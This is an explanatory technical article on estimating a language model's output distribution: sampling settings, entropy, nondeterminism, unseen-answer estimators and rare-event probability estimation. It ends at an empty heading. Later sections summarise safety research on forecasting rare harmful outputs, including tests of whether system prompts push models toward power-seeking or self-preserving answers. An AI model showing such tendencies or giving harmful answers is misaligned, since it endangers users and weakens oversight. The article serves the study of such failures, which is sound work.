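# Mapping the Output Distribution of a Generative Model

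## What an output distribution is and how a model produces it

A generative language model takes text as input and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Its output distribution is the full set of these probabilities for one input under given sampling settings. A chatbot user normally sees only one sample from this distribution, and cannot tell whether the model would give the same answer to the same question nine times in ten or once in a million. Researchers map the distribution to find which answers are most probable and how much total probability lies in the tail, the many outputs that are each improbable.

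A single answer from a model doesn't show how probable that answer was. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the prompt "Name a random city in the world" at its default settings. The vast majority of the replies were "Valparaíso, Chile", though they give no exact count. Someone who asked only once could mistake Valparaíso for a random pick from thousands of cities. It is in fact a mode, an answer more probable than the alternatives around it. The pattern is an example of mode collapse, in which outputs concentrate on a few answers when many would be valid or when someone wanted a wider distribution.

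The same model gave different answers in another set-up. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), by Tomáš Bruckner, uses one-word questions to identify models by the answers they tend to give, and *GPT-5.5 Behavioral Fingerprint*, a commercial page, displays the paper's open data for GPT-5.5. Out of 30 replies to a random-city question, 9 were Valencia, 8 Lisbon and 6 Kyoto, and none were Valparaíso. An answer with a probability of one half would be absent from all 30 replies about once in a billion attempts, so the two set-ups clearly produced different distributions. Bruckner placed a fixed instruction to answer in one word before the question, but other settings may also have differed, and nobody has isolated the cause.

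Such an instruction is called a system prompt. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that the software silently puts it before whatever the user types, and that the model computes its probabilities from the combined text. A map of outputs therefore holds for one exact input, including the system prompt.

### From next tokens to whole outputs

Models build text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In an illustration by Jurafsky and Martin, the model follows "So long and thanks for" with "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33 and "your" with 0.15. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picked "all", the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77 at the next step. The chance of continuing with "all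 the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

The same multiplication runs to the end of the output. For an input *x* and an output *y* made of *d* tokens,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_d | x, y₁, …, y_{d−1})

This does not assume that tokens are independent of each other, since every factor already takes account of all the tokens before it.

Every long output is improbable, even when each of its tokens is highly probable. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability below one in a billion.

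The other is that greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token each time, need not produce the most likely output. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.55 or B with probability 0.45, and that A leads to ten equally probable endings while B leads to only one. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces an output with probability 0.055, while the output that starts with B has probability 0.45. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* describe greedy decoding as a local maximisation. Beam search, which extends several partial outputs at once, only approximates global maximisation.

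Reasoning models generate a working text before the visible answer. The probability of "Valparaíso" is then a sum over all the working texts that could lead to it, and nobody can compute that sum directly.

### Temperature and truncation

Inside the model each token has a raw score, and the software converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature is a number T that divides the scores first:

p_T(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T)

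where s(w) is the score of token w and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The effect is the same as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it. Take three tokens with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 at temperature 1:

| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C | Entropy (nats) | Effective number |
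|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.17 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 1.85 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 2.56 |

At temperature 2, for instance, the square roots of the three probabilities are 0.894, 0.387 and 0.224, and dividing each by their sum gives the bottom row. As T approaches 0, token A's probability approaches 1, which is why greedy decoding is usually called "temperature zero".

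These changes compound over the length of an output, so a setting with a mild effect on one token can have a large effect on a paragraph. The probability of sampling a token like A at each of ten consecutive steps is 0.107 at temperature 1 and about 0.005 at temperature 2, roughly twenty times lower.

Truncation removes tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities together reach a threshold p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. In the example, top-k with k = 2 and top-p with p = 0.9 both drop token C and leave A with 0.84 and B with 0.16. Temperature can change which tokens top-p keeps. If the software applies temperature 2 first, A and B together reach only 0.85, so token C stays in.

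The University of Washington slides show why samplers cut off the tail of low-probability tokens. After "The city of Paris is", their sample from the full distribution continues "accordion Tuesday gravel", while their top-p sample is a sensible remark about architecture. However, after truncation, any output containing a removed token has a probability of exactly zero, so more sampling will never reveal it. Truncation also doesn't fix a lack of variety, since Banayeeanzade and colleagues find good and bad tokens interleaved in the ranking.

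### Measuring spread and difference

The last two columns of the table put a number on spread. Entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

summed over the alternatives. It is 0 when one alternative has all the probability and highest when all are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, with base-2 logarithms the bit. The exponential of the entropy is easier to read, because it gives the effective number of alternatives: how many equally likely options would have the same entropy. At temperature 1 the three tokens are worth 1.85 options, even though there are three of them.

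GPT-5.5 named eight different cities in its one-word answers, with an entropy of 2.51 bits, or 5.7 effective cities. An entropy estimate from thirty draws tends to be too low. Banayeeanzade and colleagues divide the effective number of valid answers by the number of valid answers that exist, so a ratio of 1 means an even spread over all of them. Using this ratio assumes that every valid answer is equally desirable, which is reasonable for random cities but much less so for advice.

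Entropy doesn't depend on which answers are likely. A coin that lands heads 28 times in 30 and one that lands tails 28 times in 30 have the same entropy. Researchers often compare two distributions using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each output. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and it equals the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of outputs. The total variation distance between the two coins is 0.87. Between the three-token distributions at temperatures 1 and 2, it is about 0.21.

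### Why temperature zero still varies

In principle, greedy decoding always returns the same text for the same input, but hosted models often don't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines (2025) trace this to rounding and changes in batch size. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one user's probabilities shift slightly with other users' traffic.

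The shift can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, and the text that follows can then differ too. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When Thinking Machines used replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

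That fix slows SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, by about 34% on average, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). SGLang also lets the operator set a request's random seed and so exactly repeat a sample drawn above temperature zero. People who query somebody else's server have no such control, and *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, reports that some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of zero.

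The problem persists at higher temperatures because the distribution itself changes slightly from run to run. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) recorded token probabilities instead of finished texts while four open models answered exam questions in batches of 2 to 16. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between runs, by similar amounts in all four models, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed.

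### Grouping wordings into answers

"Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris" are separate outputs with separate probabilities, but a person who asked the question would count one answer. An answer class is a group of outputs that count as the same answer. Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi (2025), in *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation*, write its probability as a sum over all the wordings *s* in the class *c*:

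p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), for all s in c

A map exaggerates variety unless it groups texts with the same meaning into one answer class. A long answer can have thousands of wordings, each with a tiny probability, so a count of distinct texts would show a wide spread even if the meaning never changed. Entropy over answer classes is called semantic entropy and is used as a measure of uncertainty.

Grouping outputs into classes requires deciding which ones count as the same. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models and found no agreed unit for comparing text. One researcher had asked for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots differed, but the boy was always named Joe and the dog Fido. These stories form a single class if grouped by name, but many if grouped by plot. Either grouping is valid, but a figure for "diversity"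 means little unless its author says which one was used.

Exact match is the simplest method. It works well for multiple-choice tests, where, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) points out, the answer is a single letter. *One Token Is Enough* extends it to one-word answers by first standardizing capitalization, punctuation and the way digits are written. On free text, exact match counts different wordings of the same answer as different answers. It can also count two different answers as the same, because "Valencia" may mean the city in Spain or the one in Venezuela.

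Two-way entailment groups sentences by meaning. A second model judges whether text A implies text B and whether B implies A, and puts them in one class if both hold. This method can separate answers that most readers would count as the same, such as "Paris, on the Seine" and "Paris", because the first implies the second but the second doesn't imply the first. Sameness of meaning should also be transitive, but the model may match A with B and B with C yet not A with C. The classes can then depend on the order of the comparisons.

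Embedding clustering uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects lie close together, and then groups nearby texts. It takes little enough compute to run on very large samples. When it makes mistakes, it usually merges texts that differ in meaning. For example, "the capital is Paris" and "the capital is not Paris" share nearly all their words and may land in the same cluster. The number of clusters also depends on how close the analyst decides two texts must be to count as the same.

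The most flexible option is to have another language model act as a judge and group the outputs, following written instructions about what counts as the same. Banayeeanzade and colleagues use a judge for the related task of deciding whether an output is valid. They checked its labels against human annotators but still call them approximate, because they depend on the scoring instructions and the cutoff. A judge's groupings are approximate for the same reason.

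### One prompt and its paraphrases

Everything so far concerns repeated draws for one fixed input. A paraphrase set, which is several wordings of a prompt meant to ask for the same thing, raises the separate question of whether the distribution itself changes with the wording. When the researchers interviewed by Reif and colleagues edited a prompt in their daily work and saw a new kind of output, they could not tell whether the edit had caused it or the old prompt would have produced it on another draw.

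Pooling samples from different phrasings of a prompt can make a model look more random than it is under any one of them. In the data from *GPT-5.5 Behavioral Fingerprint*, GPT-5.5 answered a request for a coin flip with tails 28 times out of 30 in English and 7 times out of 30 in Chinese, a total variation distance of 0.70. The pooled result is 35 tails in 60, which looks like a nearly fair coin, even though the model strongly favored tails in English and heads in Chinese. Translation is an extreme form of paraphrase, but the arithmetic is the same for milder ones.

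A cleaner design repeats the identical prompt, varies the prompt separately, and compares the results. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) did this at temperature zero. With identical prompts, the share of distinct outputs was about 0.24 for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for Meta's llama3.1-8b. With altered prompts, it rose to 0.57 and 0.27. In both models, changes of wording added much more variety than run-to-run noise did. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text whether or not the prompt had changed, so counting distinct texts could no longer separate the two sources. At any temperature, the count also doesn't distinguish a change in the answer from a change in phrasing alone.

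## Estimating the outputs a sample has missed

The answers missing from a sample may together hold a good deal of the probability. Ecologists face the same difficulty when they trap a few hundred insects and want to know how many species live in the forest. Statisticians call this the unseen-species problem. The methods for solving it apply to language models almost unchanged, with sampled outputs in place of insects and answer classes in place of species. The quantity to estimate is the missing mass, the total probability of the answer classes that have not appeared in the sample. It equals the probability that the next output will belong to a new class.

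### Counting the answers seen once

The usual estimate of the missing mass is the number of answers seen exactly once, divided by the size of the sample. I. J. Good published it in 1953, and statisticians call it the Good-Turing estimator.

It works because each answer in a sample of n can be treated as a new draw and compared with the other n − 1. The answer's class is new if none of the others belong to it, which happens exactly when the answer is a singleton, the only member of its class in the sample. If there are f₁ singletons, f₁ of the n comparisons find a new class, so f₁/n is a natural estimate of the probability that the next draw will belong to an unseen class.

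The algebra agrees. A class with probability pᵢ appears exactly once in n independent draws with probability n pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Summing over all the classes and dividing by n gives

E[f₁]/n = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

Each term on the right is a class's probability times the chance that n − 1 draws miss it, so the sum is the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws. The estimate is therefore right on average for a sample one draw smaller than the real one, a difference that hardly matters. This holds for any number of classes with any probabilities, as long as the draws are independent and come from one unchanging distribution.

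Suppose ten answers to a question fall into classes of sizes 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Three classes were seen only once (f₁ = 3), so the estimated missing mass is 3/10, or 0.3. A rough standard error is √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of classes seen twice. Here that is √5/10, or 0.22, so ten answers can suggest that some mass is missing but give little idea of how much. GPT-5.5's thirty one-word answers to the random-city question give a somewhat more precise estimate. Their counts and entropy together imply that three cities came up exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is about 0.10, with a standard error of 0.09.

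The estimator is unreliable at both extremes. Ten identical answers give an estimated missing mass of zero, yet a class with probability 0.2 will be absent from ten draws about 11% of the time. If all ten answers differ, the estimate is 1, which shows little more than that the sample is too small. Long texts compared word for word nearly always produce this result.

### Correcting the entropy

The plain entropy of the ten answers, calculated using the observed shares as the true probabilities, is 1.36 nats, or 3.9 effective answers. Estimates made this way are too low on average because unseen classes contribute nothing to them.

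Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen published a correction in 2003, also for ecologists. They first multiply every observed share by 1 − f₁/n, here 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for the classes nobody has seen. Then they divide each class's term in the entropy sum by the chance that a class of that size would appear in the sample at all:

H = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ / (1 − (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ), where qᵢ is the reduced share

| Class size | Observed share | Plain term | Reduced share | Chance of appearing in ten draws | Corrected term |
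|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.347 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.372 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.353 |
| 1 (three such classes) | 0.1 each | 0.230 each | 0.07 each | 0.52 | 0.361 each |

A class with probability 0.07 appears in only about half of all samples of ten. The correction therefore counts each singleton roughly twice, once for itself and once for a similar class that the sample missed. The corrected entropy is 1.81 nats, or 6.1 effective answers, and nearly all of the increase comes from the singletons.

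### Coverage of probability and coverage of classes

The same ten answers also give an estimate of how many classes exist. If the five observed classes are 70% of all classes, there are 5/0.7, or about 7, in total. The general formula is kn/(n − f₁), where k is the number of classes observed.

Coverage can mean either the share of the probability that the observed classes hold or the share of all classes that the sample contains. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) mixes up the two. It defines coverage as the share of classes but calculates it with 1 − f₁/n, which estimates the share of probability.

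The two coverages can differ greatly. If a model gives one answer with a probability of 0.9 and a hundred others with a probability of 0.001 each, a typical sample of ten contains the common answer nine times and one of the rare ones once. That sample covers about 90% of the probability but only 2 of the 101 classes, and the formula gives an estimate of 2.2 classes. The two coverages agree when all classes are equally probable. Otherwise the unseen classes tend to be rarer than the seen ones, so more of them fit into the missing mass and the formula's estimate is too low. In the worked example, 7 is therefore better read as a cautious minimum than as a best guess.

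### How far ten samples fall short

Many studies of semantic entropy take ten samples per question. McCabe and colleagues tested whether that is enough. If the probabilities of five classes follow Zipf's law, so that the second class is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on, the rarest class appears less than once in ten draws on average.

In one study, researchers sampled answers at temperature 1 from five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. They approximated the true entropy with the entropy of 100 answers, weighted by the models' own probabilities. The plain entropy of ten answers was, on average, lower than this reference value. The Chao-Shen correction improved the estimate, and the researchers' own hybrid estimator improved it more.

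The hybrid adds a second way of counting classes. A model trained to judge entailment scores how strongly each answer implies each other answer. These scores become the links of a network, and a formula from graph theory counts the network's loosely separate clumps. The hybrid uses the larger of this count and the Good-Turing count, or the network count alone when every answer is a singleton. The observed number of classes divided by the hybrid count replaces 1 − f₁/n in the Chao-Shen formula. The errors below are mean squared errors at ten samples, from the best to the worst of the five models.

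| Questions | Plain entropy | Chao-Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (general knowledge, one right answer) | 0.09–0.68 | 0.08–0.56 | 0.06–0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 0.18–1.43 | 0.15–0.91 | 0.12–0.75 |
| POTATO (many right answers) | 0.35–1.91 | 0.29–1.58 | 0.24–0.73 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 1.64–2.04 | 0.96–1.31 | 0.69–0.83 |

The hybrid had the smallest error for all five models on all four sets. Its typical error on BioASQ is still large, at 0.8 to 0.9, which is more than a factor of two in the effective number of answers if the logarithms are natural. The true shortfall may be larger, because an entropy estimated from 100 answers is also somewhat too low. McCabe and colleagues reply that each further group of ten answers was adding very little information well before the hundredth answer.

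The corrections can also overshoot. On three POTATO questions, Google's Gemma-3-12B gave the same answer nearly every time, but a rare alternative happened to appear among the first ten answers. This led the hybrid to predict many more rare answers, and its estimates were about ten times too high. The sample of 100 for each question contained only those two answers.

POTATO also shows why nobody can work out the missing classes from the question alone. One of its 131 questions asks for a piece by Beethoven and has 722 acceptable answers. For each question, a person sorted 100 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini into classes. Across questions, the number of classes the model produced had little to do with the number of acceptable answers.

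Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, aim at still smaller samples. Their estimator, SHADE, uses classes seen twice as well as singletons, and blends the result with a count from a network of answers. How it blends them depends on the estimated missing mass. They compared its class counts with the number of classes in 100 answers to the same question:

| Samples | Classes observed | Good-Turing | SHADE |
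|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.18 | 3.66 | 2.86 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 3.01 |
| 50 | 1.54 | 1.43 | 1.14 |

These are average absolute errors, in classes. SHADE's advantage is clearest at five samples, but even there it misses by almost three classes. The benchmark is also a little odd, because it uses the number of classes in 100 answers rather than the number the model can produce. An estimator that correctly predicted classes beyond the hundredth answer would score worse. A better count also isn't necessarily more useful. At ten samples, the plain entropy was slightly better than SHADE at flagging wrong answers, which a later section discusses.

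### Extrapolating to what a model could say

A bolder use of the same statistics is to predict how many new classes would appear if sampling continued. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) use a method called KnowSum to estimate how much a model knows. They asked nine models 30,000 times for a list of 20 mathematical theorems and 3,000 times for a list of 50 human diseases. Software checked each name against reference databases, merged different names for the same thing, and counted how often each item appeared.

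The raw formula for the number of new classes in the next t × n draws is

t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − t⁴ f₄ + …

where f₃ is the number of classes seen three times, and so on. For the ten answers in the worked example and ten more draws (t = 1), it predicts 3 − 1 + 1, or 3 new classes. For a thousand more draws (t = 100), it predicts about ten billion, because the class seen five times enters with a weight of 100⁵. KnowSum therefore uses a smoothed version, which shrinks the later terms and drops everything after the k-th, with k set to 6, 8 or 10.

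Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express 20 to 50% of their estimated knowledge, though individual figures range from 10% to 100% depending on the model and the task. The estimates also change rankings. GPT-3.5 named more different theorems than GPT-4o (868 versus 702), but its estimated total is lower (1,064 versus 1,189).

These figures depend on extrapolating a long way. Li and colleagues checked the predictions by hiding part of the data, and the predicted and actual numbers of new theorems matched closely. In those checks t was at most 3, whereas the headline estimates use t = 100. They report that the estimates level off at around t = 80, and treat the value at 100 as the model's total knowledge. But the smoothed formula levels off whatever the data are. As t grows, its weights approach fixed numbers, and with k = 8 the prediction settles at

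8f₁ − 28f₂ + 56f₃ − 70f₄ + …

So the plateau is not evidence that a model has run out of theorems. If every item in a sample were a singleton, the method would estimate that the model had expressed 10 to 15% of its knowledge, whether it could produce a thousand more items or a billion. The figures for all nine models on the biomedical question-answering task fall in this range, so they may reflect the formula more than the models.

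The estimates also probably don't measure knowledge. They imply that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters knows 1,331 theorems, while Anthropic's much more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet knows 201. Claude more likely repeated the same few theorems in response to this prompt. Clearer instructions and a higher temperature both raised the estimated totals, although neither adds to a model's knowledge of mathematics. KnowSum is more convincing as an estimate of how many different items a model would produce from one prompt at one temperature, over a few times the original number of draws rather than a hundred times.

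### Outputs too rare to sample

A rare output with probability p is absent from n draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 0.05 when n ≈ (ln 20)/p, or about 3/p. A 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million output therefore requires about three million draws.

The rule also works in reverse. If an output never appears in n draws, its probability is below about 3/n, with the same confidence. GPT-5.5's thirty one-word city names did not include Valparaíso, so Valparaíso's probability in that set-up is below roughly 10%, but thirty answers are too few to tell whether it is 5% or one in a billion.

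Estimating an output's probability takes many more draws than seeing the output once. For an output with probability p, the relative error after n draws is about 1/√(np), so estimating p to within 10% takes around 100/p draws. If an output appears ten times in 10,000 draws, the result is compatible with any probability from about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

Estimating missed outputs matters most for safety. Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model answers billions a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million answers would almost certainly not appear in the tests, but would then happen hundreds of times a day.

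### Forecasting from the highest-risk queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a small test. Checking whether a single output shows a behavior gives little information when the behavior is rare. But every query has some probability of producing it, which they call the elicitation probability. They measure this for each query in the test, look at how fast the highest values rise as the number of queries grows, and extend the trend to larger numbers of queries.

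In most of their experiments, they chose one fixed text that shows the behavior. Computing the model's probability of producing that text takes one pass through the model, however small the probability is. They then converted each query's probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and kept the ten highest scores.

The extension relies on extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is a straight line. They fit the line to their ten points and continue it. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, the line amounts to

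−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−c)

with C and c fitted to the data. Suppose the top query in a hundred has a probability of one in a million, and the top query in a thousand has one in ten thousand. The left side has then fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. Two more steps of the same size give about 0.002 for the top query in 10,000 and 0.017 for the top query in 100,000. If the second measurement had been 0.00003 instead of 0.0001, the last figure would have been 0.003. A threefold difference in one measurement becomes a sixfold difference in the forecast, and ten points don't leave much room for averaging out such noise.

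The main tests used Claude models from 2024 and requests for dangerous information that another model had written in bulk. Each forecast was based on 100 to 1,000 queries. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Baseline |
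|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The method clearly beats the baseline, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. For both figures to hold, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So most forecasts are good but a minority are useless, and a developer can't tell beforehand which kind they have. The method is safer than the baseline in one respect, because it underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

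Errors were much smaller when the probabilities were larger. One experiment tested whether different system prompts led a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of using one fixed text. They correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases.

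None of these tests went more than three orders of magnitude beyond the original number of queries, and going from a thousand queries to a billion would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, and it may, but nobody has checked.

### Estimating small probabilities directly

The probability of one fixed text is a poor estimate of the probability of a behavior, because it leaves out every other wording of the same answer. Repeated sampling takes all wordings into account, but it again needs about 3/p samples to be likely to produce a behavior with probability p. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to estimate a small probability without having to observe the event.

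Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined this problem for language models and named it low-probability estimation. They ask how often a random input leads to a particular token when the model uses greedy decoding, so the randomness comes from the input. They ran models of one, two and four layers on more than four billion inputs to get nearly exact probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had to estimate these probabilities with 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find these tokens reliably.

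One approach is importance sampling, which draws from a substitute distribution q where the event is more common. Each draw x that shows the event counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p is the original distribution. If q makes an output a thousand times more likely, each occurrence of that output counts as a thousandth. The resulting estimate of the event's probability under p is correct on average, as long as q can produce every output that p can.

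The other approach, which avoids searching for the event, records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns n real cases into n² artificial ones, some of which may show the event. The recombination is valid only if the two parts are independent. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the better of the two.

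Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same small models again and found the ranking of methods less certain than it had seemed. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because the parts weren't really independent.

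Parulekar and Liu's alternative splits the rare event into stages. If one case in ten reaches the first level, and one in ten at each level reaches the next, then reaching the ninth level is a one-in-a-billion event whose probability can be estimated from nine easy measurements. When over- and underestimates counted equally, this method was more accurate than the older recombination method on two of the three models and about as accurate on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method could score better because it tends to overestimate. A safety auditor worried about underestimates might therefore reasonably choose a different estimator from someone trying to avoid false alarms.

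*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) extends this estimation to full answers from models with up to about 14 billion parameters. It estimates the probability of a harmful answer to a fixed query, so each figure describes the output distribution of one prompt. Importance sampling matched the results of 10,000 ordinary draws with 10 to 20 times fewer draws. About 500 draws were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000.

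Testing one answer per request can miss harmful outputs that repeated sampling finds. With greedy decoding, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 samples per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one. However, the 74% figure is very sensitive to mistakes by the automatic judge. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests as producing a harmful answer even if the model gave none.

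Importance sampling can fail without warning. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes what happens when the substitute distribution underrepresents some of the ways the event can occur. Suppose an event has a probability of one in 10,000, split equally between two kinds of answer, and the substitute produces one kind half the time and the other once in 100 million draws. A sample of 500 draws will almost certainly miss the second kind, and the estimate will look stable at half the true value. If the second kind does appear once, that draw gets a weight of 5,000, which adds 10 to the estimated probability when averaged over the 500 draws.

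Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model rather than a substitute. They periodically shift the sampling budget toward partly written outputs that look more likely to end in the rare event. They report that this is more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks. The method still needs some way to recognize which partly written outputs are likely to lead to the event.

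### Problems in the data itself

All of these methods take the classes, the draws and the queries as given, so a better formula can't correct mistakes in them.

Grouping errors matter especially here because the estimate of missing mass depends heavily on singletons. If ten answers all mean the same but the grouping method wrongly separates one, the estimated missing mass goes from 0 to 0.1. McCabe and colleagues compared their entailment method with a person's sorting and found that the method separated 11% of answer pairs even on questions where the person saw only one meaning. Wrongly separating answers raises the entropy estimate, while a small sample lowers it, so an estimate can look accurate because the two errors cancel. Wrongly merging different answers lowers the entropy estimate and can remove real singletons.

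Dependent draws make a sample look larger than it is. KnowSum treats up to 20 theorems from one reply as separate observations, but each theorem in a list depends on the ones before it, since a model usually avoids repeating what it has already written. The roughly 600,000 theorems are therefore not independent of each other, although the 30,000 replies containing them are. The same problem arises when someone asks for "another one" in the same conversation, or when the software returns a stored reply to a repeated prompt.

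The population of queries can also change after the test. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source, but note that hostile users may adapt to the model. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They then used a test set to forecast the risk on "unseen" queries, with good results. But they appear to have chosen the test set by taking a random 30% of 7,725 rewordings, 25 for each of 309 requests. Almost every "unseen" query would then have another rewording of the same request in the test set, so the result doesn't show that the forecast would hold for new requests.

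*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often twelve models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts as well as the model. The choice of prompts also matters for much simpler requests. GPT-5.5 favors heads when asked to flip a coin in Chinese, which no analysis of its coin flips in English would have predicted.

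## Reading the distribution from the model's own probabilities

Someone with access to the token probabilities can calculate the exact probability of a rare output instead of estimating it from millions of draws. They can also see what else the model might have written at each step. When the list of possible answers is short, they can calculate the probability of every answer instead of sampling. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked models for random digits and calculated the probability of every valid sequence, including all 10,000 four-digit sequences in the largest case.

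Open-ended text has no such list. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) defines a model's output space as all possible strings over its vocabulary. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token openings and a million billion three-token ones. Researchers therefore explore only part of the tree of possible continuations. They can follow many branches for a few steps, or take one finished output and try alternative tokens at different points in it.

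### Validity, diversity and two kinds of calibration

Banayeeanzade and colleagues follow many branches for a few steps. They describe a model's outputs with two numbers. Validity is the total probability of all valid outputs. Diversity is their ratio of effective to existing valid answers, with invalid outputs left aside. Suppose someone asks for a random US state and the model names a real one 90% of the time. Half of those answers are California, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 49 states. Validity is 0.9. The effective number of states is 14, so diversity is 14/50, or 0.28. (The same exponential of entropy, applied to a single step, gives the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens.)

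A next token is valid if at least one valid output continues from it. A model has order calibration if every valid next token is at least as probable as every invalid one. It has shape calibration if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid outputs that begin with it. For example, if the task is to name a US state, four of the 50 valid outputs begin with "New". A shape-calibrated model would give "New" a probability of 4/50, then give "York", "Jersey", "Mexico" and "Hampshire" a quarter each. Every state would have a probability of 1/50. A model that answered California 90% of the time, but ranked the other states above all invalid answers, would have order calibration without shape calibration.

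The order of the tokens matters because top-k, top-p and similar methods keep the highest-ranked tokens and discard the rest. If every valid token ranks above every invalid one, some cutoff separates them, and a high temperature can then spread probability among the valid tokens without allowing invalid ones. If the ranking mixes them, any cutoff will keep some invalid tokens or discard some valid ones.

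### Expanding the tree

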